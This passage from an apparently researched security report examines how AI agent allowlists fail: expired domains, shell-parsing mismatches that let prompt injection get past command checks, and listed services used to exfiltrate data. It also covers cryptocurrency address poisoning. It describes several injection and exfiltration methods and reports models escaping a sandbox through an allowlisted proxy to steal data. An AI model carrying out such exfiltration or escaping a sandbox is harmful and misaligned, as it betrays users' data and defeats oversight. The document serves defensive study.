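**Expiry dates.** An entry with an expiry date drops off the list unless someone renews it, so forgetting it makes the list shorter and safer. Web certificates also expire. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues examined 675,000 certificates that had outlived their domains' registrations and found that issuers had cancelled only 4.3% of them early. The rest stayed valid until they expired, and half of all the certificates lasted 75 days or more after the domain lapsed. Shorter validity periods reduce this gap, and industry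 rules will limit new certificates to 47 days by 2029.

Certificates can renew automatically because software can check who controls a domain, but renewing an allowlist entry properly requires someone to judge whether the agent still needs it. The small firm's office agent has ten entries, so a quarterly review would mean 40 decisions a year. A company with 500 entries would face 2,000, and its staff might start renewing them without looking. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues found that domains mostly lapse just after an anniversary of their registration, so a yearly check timed for that date would take less work than quarterly reviews.

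The named owner of an allowlist entry is the person responsible for knowing why it exists. Naming an owner takes little effort and doesn't detect changes by itself, but it gives reviewers someone to ask and alerts a recipient. On the night of the Across hijack, a named owner could have suspended the entry as soon as the news came out. The record of owners also needs updating when people change jobs, because the entries they leave behind are the most likely to go stale.

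Monitoring domain registrations is the defense that best fits ForcedLeak. Under common endings such as .com, which the Salesforce domain used, an unpaid registration typically has about 80 days of grace periods before the name disappears from the directory. Even a weekly automated check would have given Salesforce several warnings.

PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, introduced a similar check in 2025. A criminal who buys an expired domain can receive email sent to its old addresses, including password resets for PyPI accounts. The Hacker News' *PyPI Blocks 1,800 Expired-Domain Emails to Prevent Account Takeovers* (2025) reports that between early June and mid-August PyPI stopped treating more than 1,800 email addresses as verified because their domains had begun to expire.

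The checks are easy to run, but the data has gaps. Some national registries offer no standard lookup service or omit the registration date, and privacy rules usually hide the owner's identity, so a monitor can miss a sale. Watching DNS records as well might have revealed the Across hijack within hours, but companies also change these records when they move to a new hosting provider. Someone would have to investigate each alert, or the system would sometimes block a genuine site.

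Thottungal Valapu and colleagues recommend checking control of a domain at every use where possible, which would limit an outdated record's life to minutes in most cases. This works well against expired domains but does little against a hijack, because the hijacker controls the domain at that moment and would pass the check.

**Removal of unused entries.** Legitimate use of the Salesforce entry had presumably stopped before Noma bought the domain, because a lapsed domain can't provide a service. A rule that removed entries after 90 days without use would then have removed it. The enforcement point would have to record which entry permitted each request, which takes storage and may raise privacy questions. The rule would also remove entries that are needed only occasionally. If the office agent looks up suppliers' registration numbers on the tax authority's site twice a year, the site's entry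 would be gone each time. Attackers' requests also count as use, so a hijacked agent could keep a bad entry on the list.

**Fingerprints of content.** Cursor's fix is to approve particular contents and ask again if they change, as Sedgewick and colleagues recommend for programs. This would not have helped Salesforce, because its policy covered a whole domain and its data left in the request itself, before the server had sent anything back. The fix also doesn't suit websites such as Across's, because they change too often.

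If an allowlist approves only a program's exact contents, every update needs a new approval. This can delay security fixes, and it adds to the prompts that users already approve too readily. Accepting anything with the publisher's digital signature avoids most of these prompts, but anyone who buys the publisher may also get its signing key.

A fingerprint also covers only what the software measures. Cursor checks the settings that tell it how to start or reach an MCP server. If the server runs on someone else's computer, its operator can change what the tools do without altering the settings on the user's computer, and Cursor's check would not detect the change.

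## How a command is compared with the list

A well-chosen, up-to-date entry can still fail if the enforcement point incorrectly predicts what a request will do. A domain is fairly simple to compare with a list because it is a short name in a strict format. A shell command is harder because it is a line in a small programming language, and the enforcement point must determine what the line will do before it runs.

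### Two interpretations of the same line

Suppose the office agent wants to find every invoice that mentions the paper merchant.

1. The agent writes a command as a line of text.
2. The enforcement point splits the line into parts and picks out the name of each program.
3. It looks for those names on the allowlist. The search program has an entry, so it permits the command.
4. It passes the original line to the shell, the program that carries out typed commands. The shell (often one called Bash) splits the line again by its own rules. It removes quotation marks, replaces placeholders with stored values, and may run one command to produce part of another.
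5. The shell starts the programs it has found, and each program interprets its own options.

The defence works only if the enforcement point and the shell find the same commands in the line. If the enforcement point misses a command that the shell finds, the shell runs it unchecked. An attacker who can influence the agent's commands through prompt injection can therefore look for lines that the two programs interpret differently.

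This kind of flaw is much older than AI agents. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, calls it an interpretation conflict. *CWE-436*, the catalogue entry, dates from 2006 and says it generally occurs in firewalls, antivirus software and similar go-betweens. The catalogue places it among faults that arise between components that each behave correctly, so testing either component alone may not reveal it.

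In February 2026, OpenClaw's developers fixed three allowlist bypasses as separate bugs. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) traces all three to the assumption that software can predict what a command will do by analysing its text. Li (2026), in *ParseGap*, counted 171 public advisories about bypassed command approvals between July 2025 and October 2026. OpenClaw accounted for 113 and ten other agents for the remaining 58. The counts partly depend on how closely researchers have examined each product, so they are a poor guide to which is safest.

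File paths can cause a similar mismatch. *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found an approval bypass in six coding assistants. The bypass involved symbolic links, which redirect a program from one file location to another, so the program may change a different file from the one named in the request.

### Harmless programs with dangerous options

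A harmful command can be permitted even when the enforcement point correctly identifies which program the shell will run. Many standard programs do more than their names suggest. A program that finds files can also delete them, and some that display or sort text can overwrite a file or start another program. An allowlist entry that names only the program permits all of these actions. Attackers also misuse permitted programs on ordinary office computers.

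Li tested how eight coding agents handle such options. Li gave each test command to each product's unmodified checker and also ran it in Bash inside an isolated container, recording which programs started and which files changed. A checker failed if it permitted a command whose recorded effects broke the policy. In 55 cases, the command used a standard program to write to a file or launch another program. Each of the eight checkers permitted between 9 and 47 of these.

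Li then let two recent models operate the eight complete agents. At least one attack succeeded in each of the 16 pairings, and in 14 of them an attack succeeded despite restrictions Li had configured. The results show that products with quite different checkers share the problem. They don't show how often a typical attack would work, because Li chose the cases to expose weaknesses.

A program may also follow settings that aren't in the command. Git, which most programmers use to track changes to their code, takes some instructions from a settings file inside the project. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws that could let such settings run an attacker's commands in seven coding agents. Four were still unpatched when the article appeared in September.

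### The GuardFall survey

The security company Adversa AI bypassed a filter of 30 forbidden patterns in an agent called Hermes, then checked ten other popular open-source agents for the same weakness. *GuardFall*, which the company published on June 30, 2026, reports that ten of the eleven agents were vulnerable in at least one common configuration.

The researchers gave test commands directly to each product's filter, if it had one. They also ran the vulnerable agents with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and planted instructions in material such as project documentation and MCP server output. After each run, they checked whether the agent had damaged a marker file.

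The test commands exploited five general features of shells and programs:

- quotation marks that the shell removes
- placeholders that it fills in
- commands nested inside other commands
- encoded text that a later step decodes and runs
- ordinary programs with destructive options

| How the agent guards commands | Agents | What Adversa AI found |
|---|---|---|
| Searches the text for forbidden patterns | Hermes, opencode, Goose | opencode missed 16 of 16 test commands and Goose 22 of 23 |
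| Splits the command into words before comparing it | Cline (optional feature), Roo Code | Cline missed 2 of 13 and Roo Code 4 of 18 |
| Has no filter and relies on the user's approval | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | No protection once automatic approval is on |
| Runs commands in a disposable container | OpenHands, SWE-agent | Protected by default, but not in the optional local mode |
| Checks each command in five steps | Continue | None of 21 test commands ran without approval |

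The headline figure of ten out of eleven therefore combines different weaknesses. Only five of the ten agents had a filter that the test commands got past. The other five either had no filter or had a container that worked until the user turned it off.

The attacks also required the model to issue the harmful command and the software to run it without asking anyone. Sonnet 4.6 refused when the researchers asked for such a command directly, but often complied when it looked like a routine part of the job. Other models may be easier or harder to trick. In automated testing, software commonly runs commands without asking anyone.

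Adversa AI tested only open-source agents, but closed products have had similar flaws. GCVE's *GHSA-xq4m-mc3c-vvg3* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes errors in how Claude Code interpreted commands and their short options. An attacker could use these errors to get past its read-only check and run code. Anthropic has fixed them.

### What Continue did differently

Continue is a coding assistant that runs inside a code editor. It splits a command into words much as the shell would before comparing it with any rule. If the command contains a placeholder, Continue asks the user, because it can't determine what the shell will put there. If one command contains another, Continue checks the inner command too and never treats the whole command as safer than the inner one. It also asks before passing one command's output to a program that would run it as code. It refuses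 a fixed set of destructive commands even if the user's settings permit them.

In its default mode, Continue blocked or asked about all 24 attacks in the live test. It also asks about harmless commands, because many of them contain placeholders, and Adversa AI estimates that a developer will have to confirm several per session. Continue's command-line version has an automatic mode that skips these questions. In that mode, 18 of the 24 attacks ran or would have run, and only the fixed set of refusals stopped the other six.

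Adversa AI acknowledged that Continue could not recognise every dangerous option. Five months later, Li tested eight agents, including Continue, and all eight checkers permitted some standard programs with harmful options. Continue's design is clearly better than a search for forbidden text, but Adversa AI goes too far in calling it "sound".

### Forbidden commands and permitted commands

The worst results in GuardFall came from blocklists. An attacker can get a forbidden command past a blocklist by disguising its name, but an allowlist rejects the disguised name too. To get past an allowlist, the attacker has to hide the harmful part behind a permitted command or misuse that command's options.

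Cline's optional filter missed 2 of 13 test commands when it had lists of both permitted and forbidden commands, and 8 of 13 when it had only the forbidden list.

Li's results are similar. Even with a list limited to programs for inspecting files, the checkers in Roo Code, Qwen Code and Cline permitted 45.9%, 43.3% and 42.7% of 968 attack commands. With a broader list and a blocklist, the share rose to 70.4% for Roo Code and 87.0% for Qwen Code, and stayed the same for Cline. The broader list permitted more programs to begin with, so the blocklist isn't the only reason for the increases.

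Warp, a command-line program with a built-in agent, used a blocklist to decide which commands needed confirmation. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-48721* explains that Warp compared a command's text with the list before converting the text to a standard form, so a forbidden command could pass as an unlisted one. Warp fixed this in May 2026.

### Mistral Vibe and Roo Code

Two advisories from mid-October 2026 describe the same mismatch in agents that use allowlists. Both flaws have a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, according to Cornelißen.

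In Mistral Vibe, Mistral's coding agent, an attacker could hide a command inside what looked like plain data. The checker found only a harmless permitted command, but Bash ran the hidden one as well. Mistral fixed the flaw in version 2.25.4 on September 12, a month before the advisory made the details public.

Roo Code's checker simplified each command before comparing it with the list. It sometimes removed too much, so the simplified command differed from the one Bash would run, and a forbidden command could pass as a permitted one. An attacker could exploit this through text in a project file if the user had turned on automatic approval for commands, which is off by default.

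The flaw affects every version of Roo Code, and a fix is unlikely because its developers have stopped maintaining it. Roo Code (2026) announced in April that support would end on May 15, and said the extension had been downloaded more than three million times. People can still install and run it. Cornelißen advises users to switch to a maintained product.

Roo Code's developers had fixed three flaws in this part of the software. *CVE-2025-57771* (2025), from Spain's national cyber security institute, INCIBE, records a flaw in how Roo Code interpreted commands, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58370* (2025), published two weeks later, records another. OSV's *CVE-2025-65946* (2025) describes a third, which let Roo Code run commands that didn't match its allowlist. Researchers kept finding flaws after support ended, including the one in NIST's *CVE-2026-63108* (2026), published in July.

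### Better parsing

Developers can respond to each flaw by improving the parser, the code that splits a command into parts. The gap between opencode and Cline in Adversa AI's tests suggests that this helps. But the parser has to match the shell's interpretation of every line an attacker might write, and a fix usually removes only one mismatch.

Many products also share parsing code. Li found an error in a widely used Bash parser that hid a second command from both Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The affected version of Mistral Vibe was newer than the one with the September fix. Li reported the error to the developers on November 22, 2026.

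A checker that parses every command correctly can still approve a harmful one, because a project's test command runs whatever the project's author has written in its build file. In one of Adversa AI's laboratory attacks, the agent issued an ordinary test command, which ran harmful code from the build file.

### Launching programs without a shell

A more thorough approach removes the second interpretation. The enforcement point turns the agent's text into a structured plan that names each program and its options, checks the plan, and starts those programs directly. No shell interprets the text again, so a shell can't find a command in it that the check missed.

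VulnCheck's *cli mcp server 0.2.5 command allowlist bypass via shell substitution* describes a flaw in an MCP server that runs commands for agents and checks them against an allowlist. If someone turns on an optional setting that permits shell features, an attacker can nest an unlisted command inside a listed one.

Li built a system of this kind called ShellPlan. It accepts only a subset of Bash and specifies what each program's options may do. It permitted none of the 4,174 attack commands in Li's collection. In a test with ten models, attacks succeeded in 62 of 90 runs without a guard and in none with ShellPlan.

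The models completed 74 of 100 harmless tasks with ShellPlan, compared with 93 without it. Most of the drop came from smaller models, and the six strongest completed 56 of 60. The check typically took just over a thousandth of a second per task, so speed is not an obstacle.

Li designed both ShellPlan and the tests, so the tests may have favoured it, although a separate trial on commands from outside sources also went well, apart from a few known exceptions. Somebody has to write a specification for every program the agent needs, and a mistake in one would allow harmful commands again. Li's tests also left out attacks that use a permitted program to read files outside the project, so ShellPlan's perfect score doesn't show that it would stop an agent from finding private data to steal.

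### Isolation by the operating system

The operating system can limit what a command does after it starts, whatever its text looks like. If the system makes a folder read-only, a program can't change the files in it, even if the checker wrongly approved the command. Li ran 83 of the attack commands inside Codex's read-only sandbox, and none changed any of the files Li was monitoring.

This protection is valuable when it doesn't depend on the allowlist, but in Codex it did. When every part of a command matched an entry, Codex ran the command outside the sandbox, even if the user had chosen read-only mode. Adding an entry for a harmless-looking program could therefore remove the sandbox that would have limited the harm from the program's dangerous options. A safer design would let matching commands skip the prompt but still run them in the sandbox.

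HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) describes a parsing flaw in Cursor with a severity score of 9.8, which Cursor's developers took about three months to fix. They replied that "The allowlist is best-effort, not a security boundary" and advised people to use the sandbox, which was then available only on macOS.

Sandboxes also have flaws. The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026) reports that hostile text could get agents running in DeepSeek's software to turn off their file sandbox until DeepSeek fixed the flaw. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*, describes another, in which software outside the sandbox acts on something the agent has written inside it.

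The agent also needs access to the files it works on. Adversa AI points out that a container protects little if the valuable files are already inside. The office agent's sandbox could make the firm's accounting records read-only, but the agent must be able to move invoices between folders, so if hijacked it could still hide unpaid ones.

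## Listed sites that strangers can write to

Anyone can open an account on the office agent's file-sharing service, so a hijacked agent could use it to send the customer list to a thief. This is possible even though the service is reputable and has not changed hands, and the enforcement point matches its name correctly.

On many of the sites that agents need most, customers supply most of the content and decide who can read it. An administrator who lists such a site's domain means to trust the company that runs it, but also lets the agent exchange data with all of the company's customers.

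### Code hosts, registries, forms and clouds

PromptArmor suggests asking some questions before adding a domain. Can customers get their own addresses on the site and monitor who visits them? Does the site accept uploads from anyone who supplies an account key? Could the agent submit something to a place an attacker controls? For several commonly listed sites, the answer to at least one of these questions is yes.

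| Kind of site | Why people list it | How a stranger could receive data |
|---|---|---|
| Code host, such as GitHub | Agents copy projects and download files from it | The agent can publish files where everyone can read them |
| Package registry, such as npm | Agents install libraries from it | The agent can publish a package that contains the data |
| Online forms, such as Google Forms | The organisation keeps its documents on the same domain | The form's owner receives whatever the agent submits |
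| Wildcard for a cloud provider | A developer needs one storage folder or server | Any customer can rent a server whose name matches the wildcard |

When Cloudflare (2026), which rents out sandboxes for running agents' code, announced an allowlist feature, its sample list had two entries: GitHub and npm.

Attackers can also send data to the agent. PromptArmor warns that an attacker can leave further instructions on GitHub for a hijacked agent to collect. Coker (2026) reports in *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access* that strangers can plant text in the security and error logs that companies ask their agents to review.

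Willison (2026), in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, describes a flaw in Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant. Hidden text in one email could make the assistant send the contents of dozens of others, including medical and legal messages, to an attacker's Google Form. Superhuman's Content Security Policy allowed images from Google's documents domain, which also hosts Google Forms. A form can store data from a request that appears only to load something, so limiting an agent to reading would not stop this kind of leak. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the flaw.

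Vendors can make the same mistake in their default lists. Google's coding tool Antigravity limited its browser to a default list of domains. In November 2025, PromptArmor showed that the list included a site where anyone can create an address and read every request sent to it. Programmers use such sites to test their software, which may explain the entry. Google already listed data theft through prompt injection among the tool's known issues, according to Willison, and was working on a fix.

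### Sites that forward requests or contact other servers

A listed site can redirect an agent to an attacker's site by answering its request with an instruction to fetch a different address. OpenAI cites this as one reason why a list of trusted sites is not enough. A system that checks each connection against the allowlist can refuse the one to the attacker's site. The danger is greater when the software checks only the original link and then passes it to a tool that follows redirects automatically.

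Some services contact other servers without redirecting the agent. Messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram can fetch any page linked in a message to show a preview. PromptArmor found that this can leak data as soon as a hijacked agent posts a link containing private information, even though the agent itself contacts only the messaging app. Without previews, someone would normally have to click the link first.

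In May 2026, Willison described a related flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an office agent. The agent could email its own user without approval, and those emails could include images stored on outside sites. When the user opened such an email, the mail program requested the image, and that request could carry private data to the site's owner, even though the email was addressed only to the user. The data could include links that open the user's files without a password.

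### Claude Cowork and Anthropic's own service

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work. The user gives it a folder, and it runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the user's real one. Code in the virtual machine can reach only the domains on a short allowlist. One of these domains hosts the service that software uses to access Anthropic's models, which Cowork needs in order to function.

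The same service stores files for anyone with an account, and each request includes a key that identifies the account. If a hijacked agent uses an attacker's key instead of the user's, the files go to the attacker's account. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had found this problem in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed. According to *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, the chat product's default network setting was called "Package managers only", but its list also included Anthropic's service. A user could easily have thought this setting was safe.

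Rehberger reported the flaw on October 25, 2025, and Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope. On October 30, Anthropic confirmed that such flaws were in scope and that it should not have closed the report. Rehberger had suggested that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview in January 2026 without fixing the flaw. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated a theft from it. A user asked Cowork to analyse some property files using a document from the internet. Hidden text in the document made Cowork upload a loan estimate to the attacker's account. The estimate contained financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers. Cowork never asked for approval.

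The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The larger Opus 4.5 also leaked customer records in a separate test. PromptArmor gives no success rates, so the tests show that the theft was possible but not how often it would work. Neither PromptArmor nor Anthropic reports a theft from a real user.

Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, reported on January 16 that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was updating the virtual machine. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the eventual fix was close to Rehberger's suggestion. A proxy inside the virtual machine now checks every request to Anthropic's service and passes only those with the credential issued to that machine. It also blocks settings that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's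 behalf. The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell a Cowork request from any other customer's request.

Anthropic used to think of its allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now prefers to call an entry a "capability grant". InfoQ (2026) likewise concludes that listing a domain gives the agent every function available through it. To know what an entry permits, an administrator has to read the service's documentation as well as its name. Large services also add functions over time, so an entry can come to permit more without any change to the list.

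The fix covers only one of the listed sites. According to Pluto Security, which examined how Cowork works, the proxy inspects traffic to Anthropic's service but lets connections to GitHub, npm and PyPI through uninspected. Anthropic can easily recognise the credentials it issues, but it would be much harder to determine which GitHub accounts a particular user's agent should be allowed to write to.

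Anthropic still considers limits on network access essential. In one of its own exercises in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code malicious instructions that looked like a routine task. Claude sent out the employee's cloud login details in 24 of 25 repeats. Because the instructions came from the user, little about them would have looked suspicious. Anthropic concluded that only restrictions on the agent's network and file access would have prevented this.

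### Vercel Sandbox and the approved server that passed data on

Vercel, a company that hosts websites, also rents out sandboxes for running agents' code. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, August 2026) explains how Vercel limits the sites a sandbox can reach. The firewall runs outside the virtual machine, so code inside can't switch it off. When a program opens an encrypted connection, it first sends the site's name unencrypted. The firewall checks this name against the allowlist and normally lets a permitted connection through without decrypting it.

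According to Firerun's *Vercel Puts $1M on the Line to Prove Its Sandbox Holds* (2026), Vercel invited outside researchers to attack this design and offered up to $50,000 for each flaw they reported between August 18 and September 1, including ways past the firewall.

On October 12, 2026, a security start-up called AIR reported that an AI agent could leak information from a sandbox through an approved server (Smalley, 2026, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*). Servers use digital certificates to check identities, and the agent could send the approved server a specially made one. This made the approved server contact an attacker's server and pass on the information. The sandbox itself never connected to the attacker's server, so the firewall had no forbidden connection to block.

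Niv Hoffman, AIR's co-founder, said Vercel had asked for time because it did not yet know how to fix the flaw. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. AIR, the only source for these details, found no evidence that anyone had abused the flaw but could not rule it out, particularly because the flaw seemed to have existed for a long time.

Vercel has a harder problem than Anthropic had. Anthropic runs both Cowork and the service that received the stolen files, so it could decide which requests were legitimate. Vercel's customers choose the approved servers, and other companies run many of them. A firewall can control whether the sandbox connects to one of these servers, but not what the server does next.

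In July 2026, OpenAI's own models escaped from a sandbox through a server on its allowlist and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to GitLab (2026), the server was a package proxy, which fetches software libraries for the sandbox. The models used a flaw in the proxy to reach the internet, and later took datasets and cloud keys from Hugging Face. A package proxy has to contact other servers, so any flaw in it may give an agent access to more than the listed sites.

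### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

A URL, the full address of a page or file, can carry data as well as name a site. The site's owner can log every URL that visitors request. If a hijacked agent adds a private detail to a URL on an attacker's site and opens it, the attacker can read the detail in that log.

Rehberger told OpenAI in 2023 that ChatGPT could leak data like this when it displayed an image. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* gives the history. OpenAI added a first check on URLs in December 2023, but Rehberger kept finding ways around it, and the ChatGPT apps for Apple's computers and phones did not apply it.

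In 2025 the security company Radware found two more leaks. *ShadowLeak* describes one in Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads many sources and writes a report. Users could connect it to their Gmail accounts. Radware sent a user an email with hidden instructions. When the user asked for a report on recent emails, the agent found an employee's name and address in the inbox and sent them to Radware's server as part of a URL. The agent blocked Radware's early attempts, but the final version of the attack worked every time in repeated tests.

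ChatGPT restricted which sites it would display images from, but Radware found no similar restriction on the URLs that Deep Research opened directly. The requests came from OpenAI's servers, not the user's computer, so an employer with a strict allowlist on its own network could not have blocked them.

Radware reported ShadowLeak on June 18, 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and acknowledged it on September 3, and Radware published its findings on September 18, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*.

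OpenAI then prohibited ChatGPT from changing URLs, so it could open a link only exactly as it had received it. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way around this rule as well. The researchers gave the agent a set of ready-made links, and the agent revealed the private data a little at a time through its choice of which ones to open, without changing any of them.

Radware reported ZombieAgent on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only under certain conditions, such as when the link appears in a well-known public index. ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent were demonstrations by researchers, and Radware reports no real victims of either.

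Anthropic's tool for fetching web pages with Claude had a similar gap. It refused URLs that the model had put together itself but accepted links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul used this to get Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer through the links it followed. Willison wrote in July 2026 that Anthropic had closed the gap by stopping the tool from following links on fetched pages, and that the company said it had already found the problem.

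### OpenAI's check on exact URLs

On January 28, 2026, OpenAI explained how it checks links against a list built by a crawler. Before an agent automatically opens a link or loads an image, the software looks for the exact URL among those the crawler has already found on public pages, regardless of the site's reputation. If the URL isn't there, the agent has to try a different site, or the user is warned that the link may contain information from the conversation and can decide whether to open it.

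Suppose a hijacked agent adds a customer's phone number to a URL. The crawler has never had access to the number, so its records are very unlikely to contain the new URL. The URL then fails the check, even if the site is famous and reputable. The check should also catch most leaks through redirects, because a link that carries the phone number through a trusted site is itself a new URL.

An attacker can still learn something by seeing which recorded URL the agent opens, as in ZombieAgent. If the attacker's site has *N* recorded URLs, one request can reveal at most log₂ *N* bits, leaving aside its timing. For a site with 1,000 recorded pages, that is about 10 bits, or roughly three digits of a phone number, whereas Anthropic's file service accepted uploads of up to 30 megabytes, or 240 million bits. The check therefore makes it impractical to steal a large document this way, but not a short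 secret such as whether a company is about to be sold, which takes only one bit.

Rehberger says OpenAI acknowledges this remaining leak in a technical paper. He calls the check a significant improvement but not a complete solution, and points out that many large websites already have enough recorded pages for an attacker to use. He suggests slowing the leak by preventing an agent from visiting the same URL twice in a session, or by caching each page for a few minutes so that a repeat visit sends no new request. He worries that some of OpenAI's developers may not know about the check and could release a feature without it, as happened with the earlier check.

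OpenAI promises only that the agent will not quietly leak a user's data through the URL itself. A recorded page may still contain false information or instructions that hijack the agent. The check also doesn't cover data that leaves in other ways, such as the file uploads in the Cowork case. And the user can still dismiss the warning without reading it.

The crawler's record can also go out of date. A URL that was harmless when the crawler found it may belong to someone else a year later, as with expired domains on an ordinary allowlist. The new owner could change the page, although the URL would still carry no new private data.

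### Wildcards, exact domains and exact URLs

An administrator can often choose how narrow to make an entry, and each choice blocks and breaks different things.

| Entry | What it blocks | What can still leak | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildcard | Sites outside the listed family of names | Data sent to any server in the family, including one an attacker has rented | Very little |
| Exact domain | Servers with any other name | Data sent to an attacker's account on the same domain, or passed on by the site | Services that use many names or change them |
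| Exact URL already seen in public | New URLs that contain private data | Small amounts, through the choice of URL | Private links, many searches and pages too new for the crawler |

Wildcards are popular for practical reasons. Vercel recommends them for services behind content delivery networks, which store copies of a site's files on many servers. An administrator may not know all the names such a service uses, and an agent fails in confusing ways when one is missing from the allowlist.

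PromptArmor recommends listing an exact domain when the agent needs only one customer's part of a cloud service, and Tuttle recommends allowing one storage folder instead of a whole cloud network. This works well where the provider gives each customer a separate name. It helps much less with GitHub or Google Forms, where all customers share a domain. If GitHub's exact domain is listed, the agent can reach an attacker's projects there as well as the company's own.

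Checking the exact URL can separate them, and this works best for an agent that mostly reads public pages. A research assistant could do most of its work on pages that a crawler has already found. The small firm's office agent could do very little, because many of the pages it needs aren't public. A supplier's link to an invoice is private, so a public crawler should never have seen it. The accounting service's pages are behind a login, and a search on the tax authority's site may produce a URL that includes the supplier's registration number. If the firm used OpenAI's check for all these pages, the bookkeeper would get warnings all day.

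The firm would probably do better to list exact domains and restrict what a request may contain and whose account it may use. It could also ask suppliers to email invoices as attachments, and then remove the file-sharing service from the list.

If a site has to stay on the list, the firm may be able to limit when the agent can reach it. Tuttle suggests letting a coding agent use a package registry while it installs libraries, then removing that access before it runs any code it has written. The agent then can't publish anything to the registry if it reads hostile text later in the job. This suits work with clear stages, but the office agent needs the file-sharing service while it is reading strangers' invoices.

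## Address poisoning in cryptocurrency payment histories

Someone had to enter account numbers for the two suppliers the office agent may pay. The firm's payment history is a convenient source, because an account that received last month's payment without complaint is probably the right one. But copying from the history is only safe if outsiders can't add to it. Criminals can add to people's cryptocurrency transaction histories. They place lookalike addresses there and wait for someone to copy the wrong one, a fraud known as address poisoning.

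Cryptocurrency also provides unusually good evidence of how often the trick works. A blockchain records payments in a shared ledger that anyone can read, so researchers can count both failed and successful attempts.

### Why people copy addresses from past payments

On Ethereum, one of the most widely used blockchains, an address has 40 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. Hardly anyone could memorise one, and typing one is risky because nobody can reverse a payment to the wrong address. In *Blockchain Address Poisoning*, Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues (2025) found 681 payments, worth $5.5 million, that people had apparently lost through typing mistakes.

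Copying addresses is therefore a sensible habit. MetaMask, a popular wallet (a program for holding and sending cryptocurrency), lets users copy their own address with one click. According to its help page, copying saves time and generally prevents mistakes. When someone pays the same person again, the easiest address to copy is often the one in the wallet's list of past transactions.

Address poisoning works on Ethereum because people tend to keep using the same address. Most Bitcoin addresses handle only two transactions, one incoming and one outgoing, so people have less reason to go back to an old one. For *Bitcoin Address Poisoning Attacks*, Lopp searched Bitcoin's entire history and found just under 48,000 transactions that looked like address poisoning, whereas Ethereum has had tens of millions.

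Wallets usually shorten addresses because 40 characters take up too much of a small screen. Uniswap's wallet, for example, shows the first and last four. Users learn to recognise an address by its ends, so two addresses that differ only in the middle look the same.

### How a lookalike gets into the history

An attacker watches the public ledger for a payment and then uses an address with the same first and last characters as the recipient's. To get this lookalike into the sender's history, the attacker adds one of three kinds of record:

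- **A tiny transfer.** The attacker sends the victim a very small amount of real currency, often called dust, from the lookalike. The victim can't refuse it, and it appears in the history as an incoming payment.
- **A zero-value transfer.** The attacker records a transfer of nothing from the victim to the lookalike. Many tokens, which are currencies that run on top of Ethereum, allow strangers to do this because no money moves. The history then shows a payment that the victim appears to have made.
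- **A counterfeit transfer.** The attacker creates a worthless token with a name like a real one. Because the attacker also writes the token's rules, it can show a payment from the victim to the lookalike for exactly the same amount as the genuine payment.

None of these needs the victim's consent or takes any money. The theft happens later, if the victim copies the lookalike address from the history to make another payment.

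Figures in *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (Dau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) imply that about 88% of poisoning attempts looked like payments the victim had sent. People have good reason to trust such records, because they normally expect only their own payments to appear as outgoing.

### The Carnegie Mellon study

Tsuchiya and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, searched Ethereum and Binance Smart Chain for address poisoning attempts between July 2022 and June 2024. Binance Smart Chain uses the same address format as Ethereum but has much lower fees.

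The researchers started with payments in the main stablecoins, tokens designed to stay worth one dollar. For each payment, they searched roughly the next 20 minutes for a suspicious record involving an address that matched at least the first three and last four characters of the recipient's. They counted an attack as successful if the sender later paid real money to the lookalike address. Two of the researchers checked the 30 largest successes on each blockchain by hand and found no errors.

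| | Ethereum | Binance Smart Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 17,365,954 | 252,703,515 |
| Addresses targeted | 1,330,948 | 16,107,774 |
| Payments to a lookalike | 1,738 | 4,895 |
| Attempts per payment | About 10,000 | About 51,600 |
| Total sent to lookalikes | $79.3 million | $4.5 million |
| Median payment | $2,160 | $85 |

Across both blockchains, 270 million attempts led to 6,633 payments worth $83.8 million, a success rate of about one in 40,700. CyLab (2026), the university's security institute, gives the rate as roughly one in 10,000, but that applies only to Ethereum.

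The rate per attempt understates the risk to an individual user, because attackers try the same people repeatedly. On Ethereum, 1,502 of the 1.33 million targeted addresses, about one in 890, sent money to a lookalike. Attackers also preferred accounts that held a lot of money or made many payments. In 79% of the successful attacks on Ethereum, the victim's payment history contained several competing lookalikes. Victims disproportionately chose the one that most resembled the real address or had appeared first.

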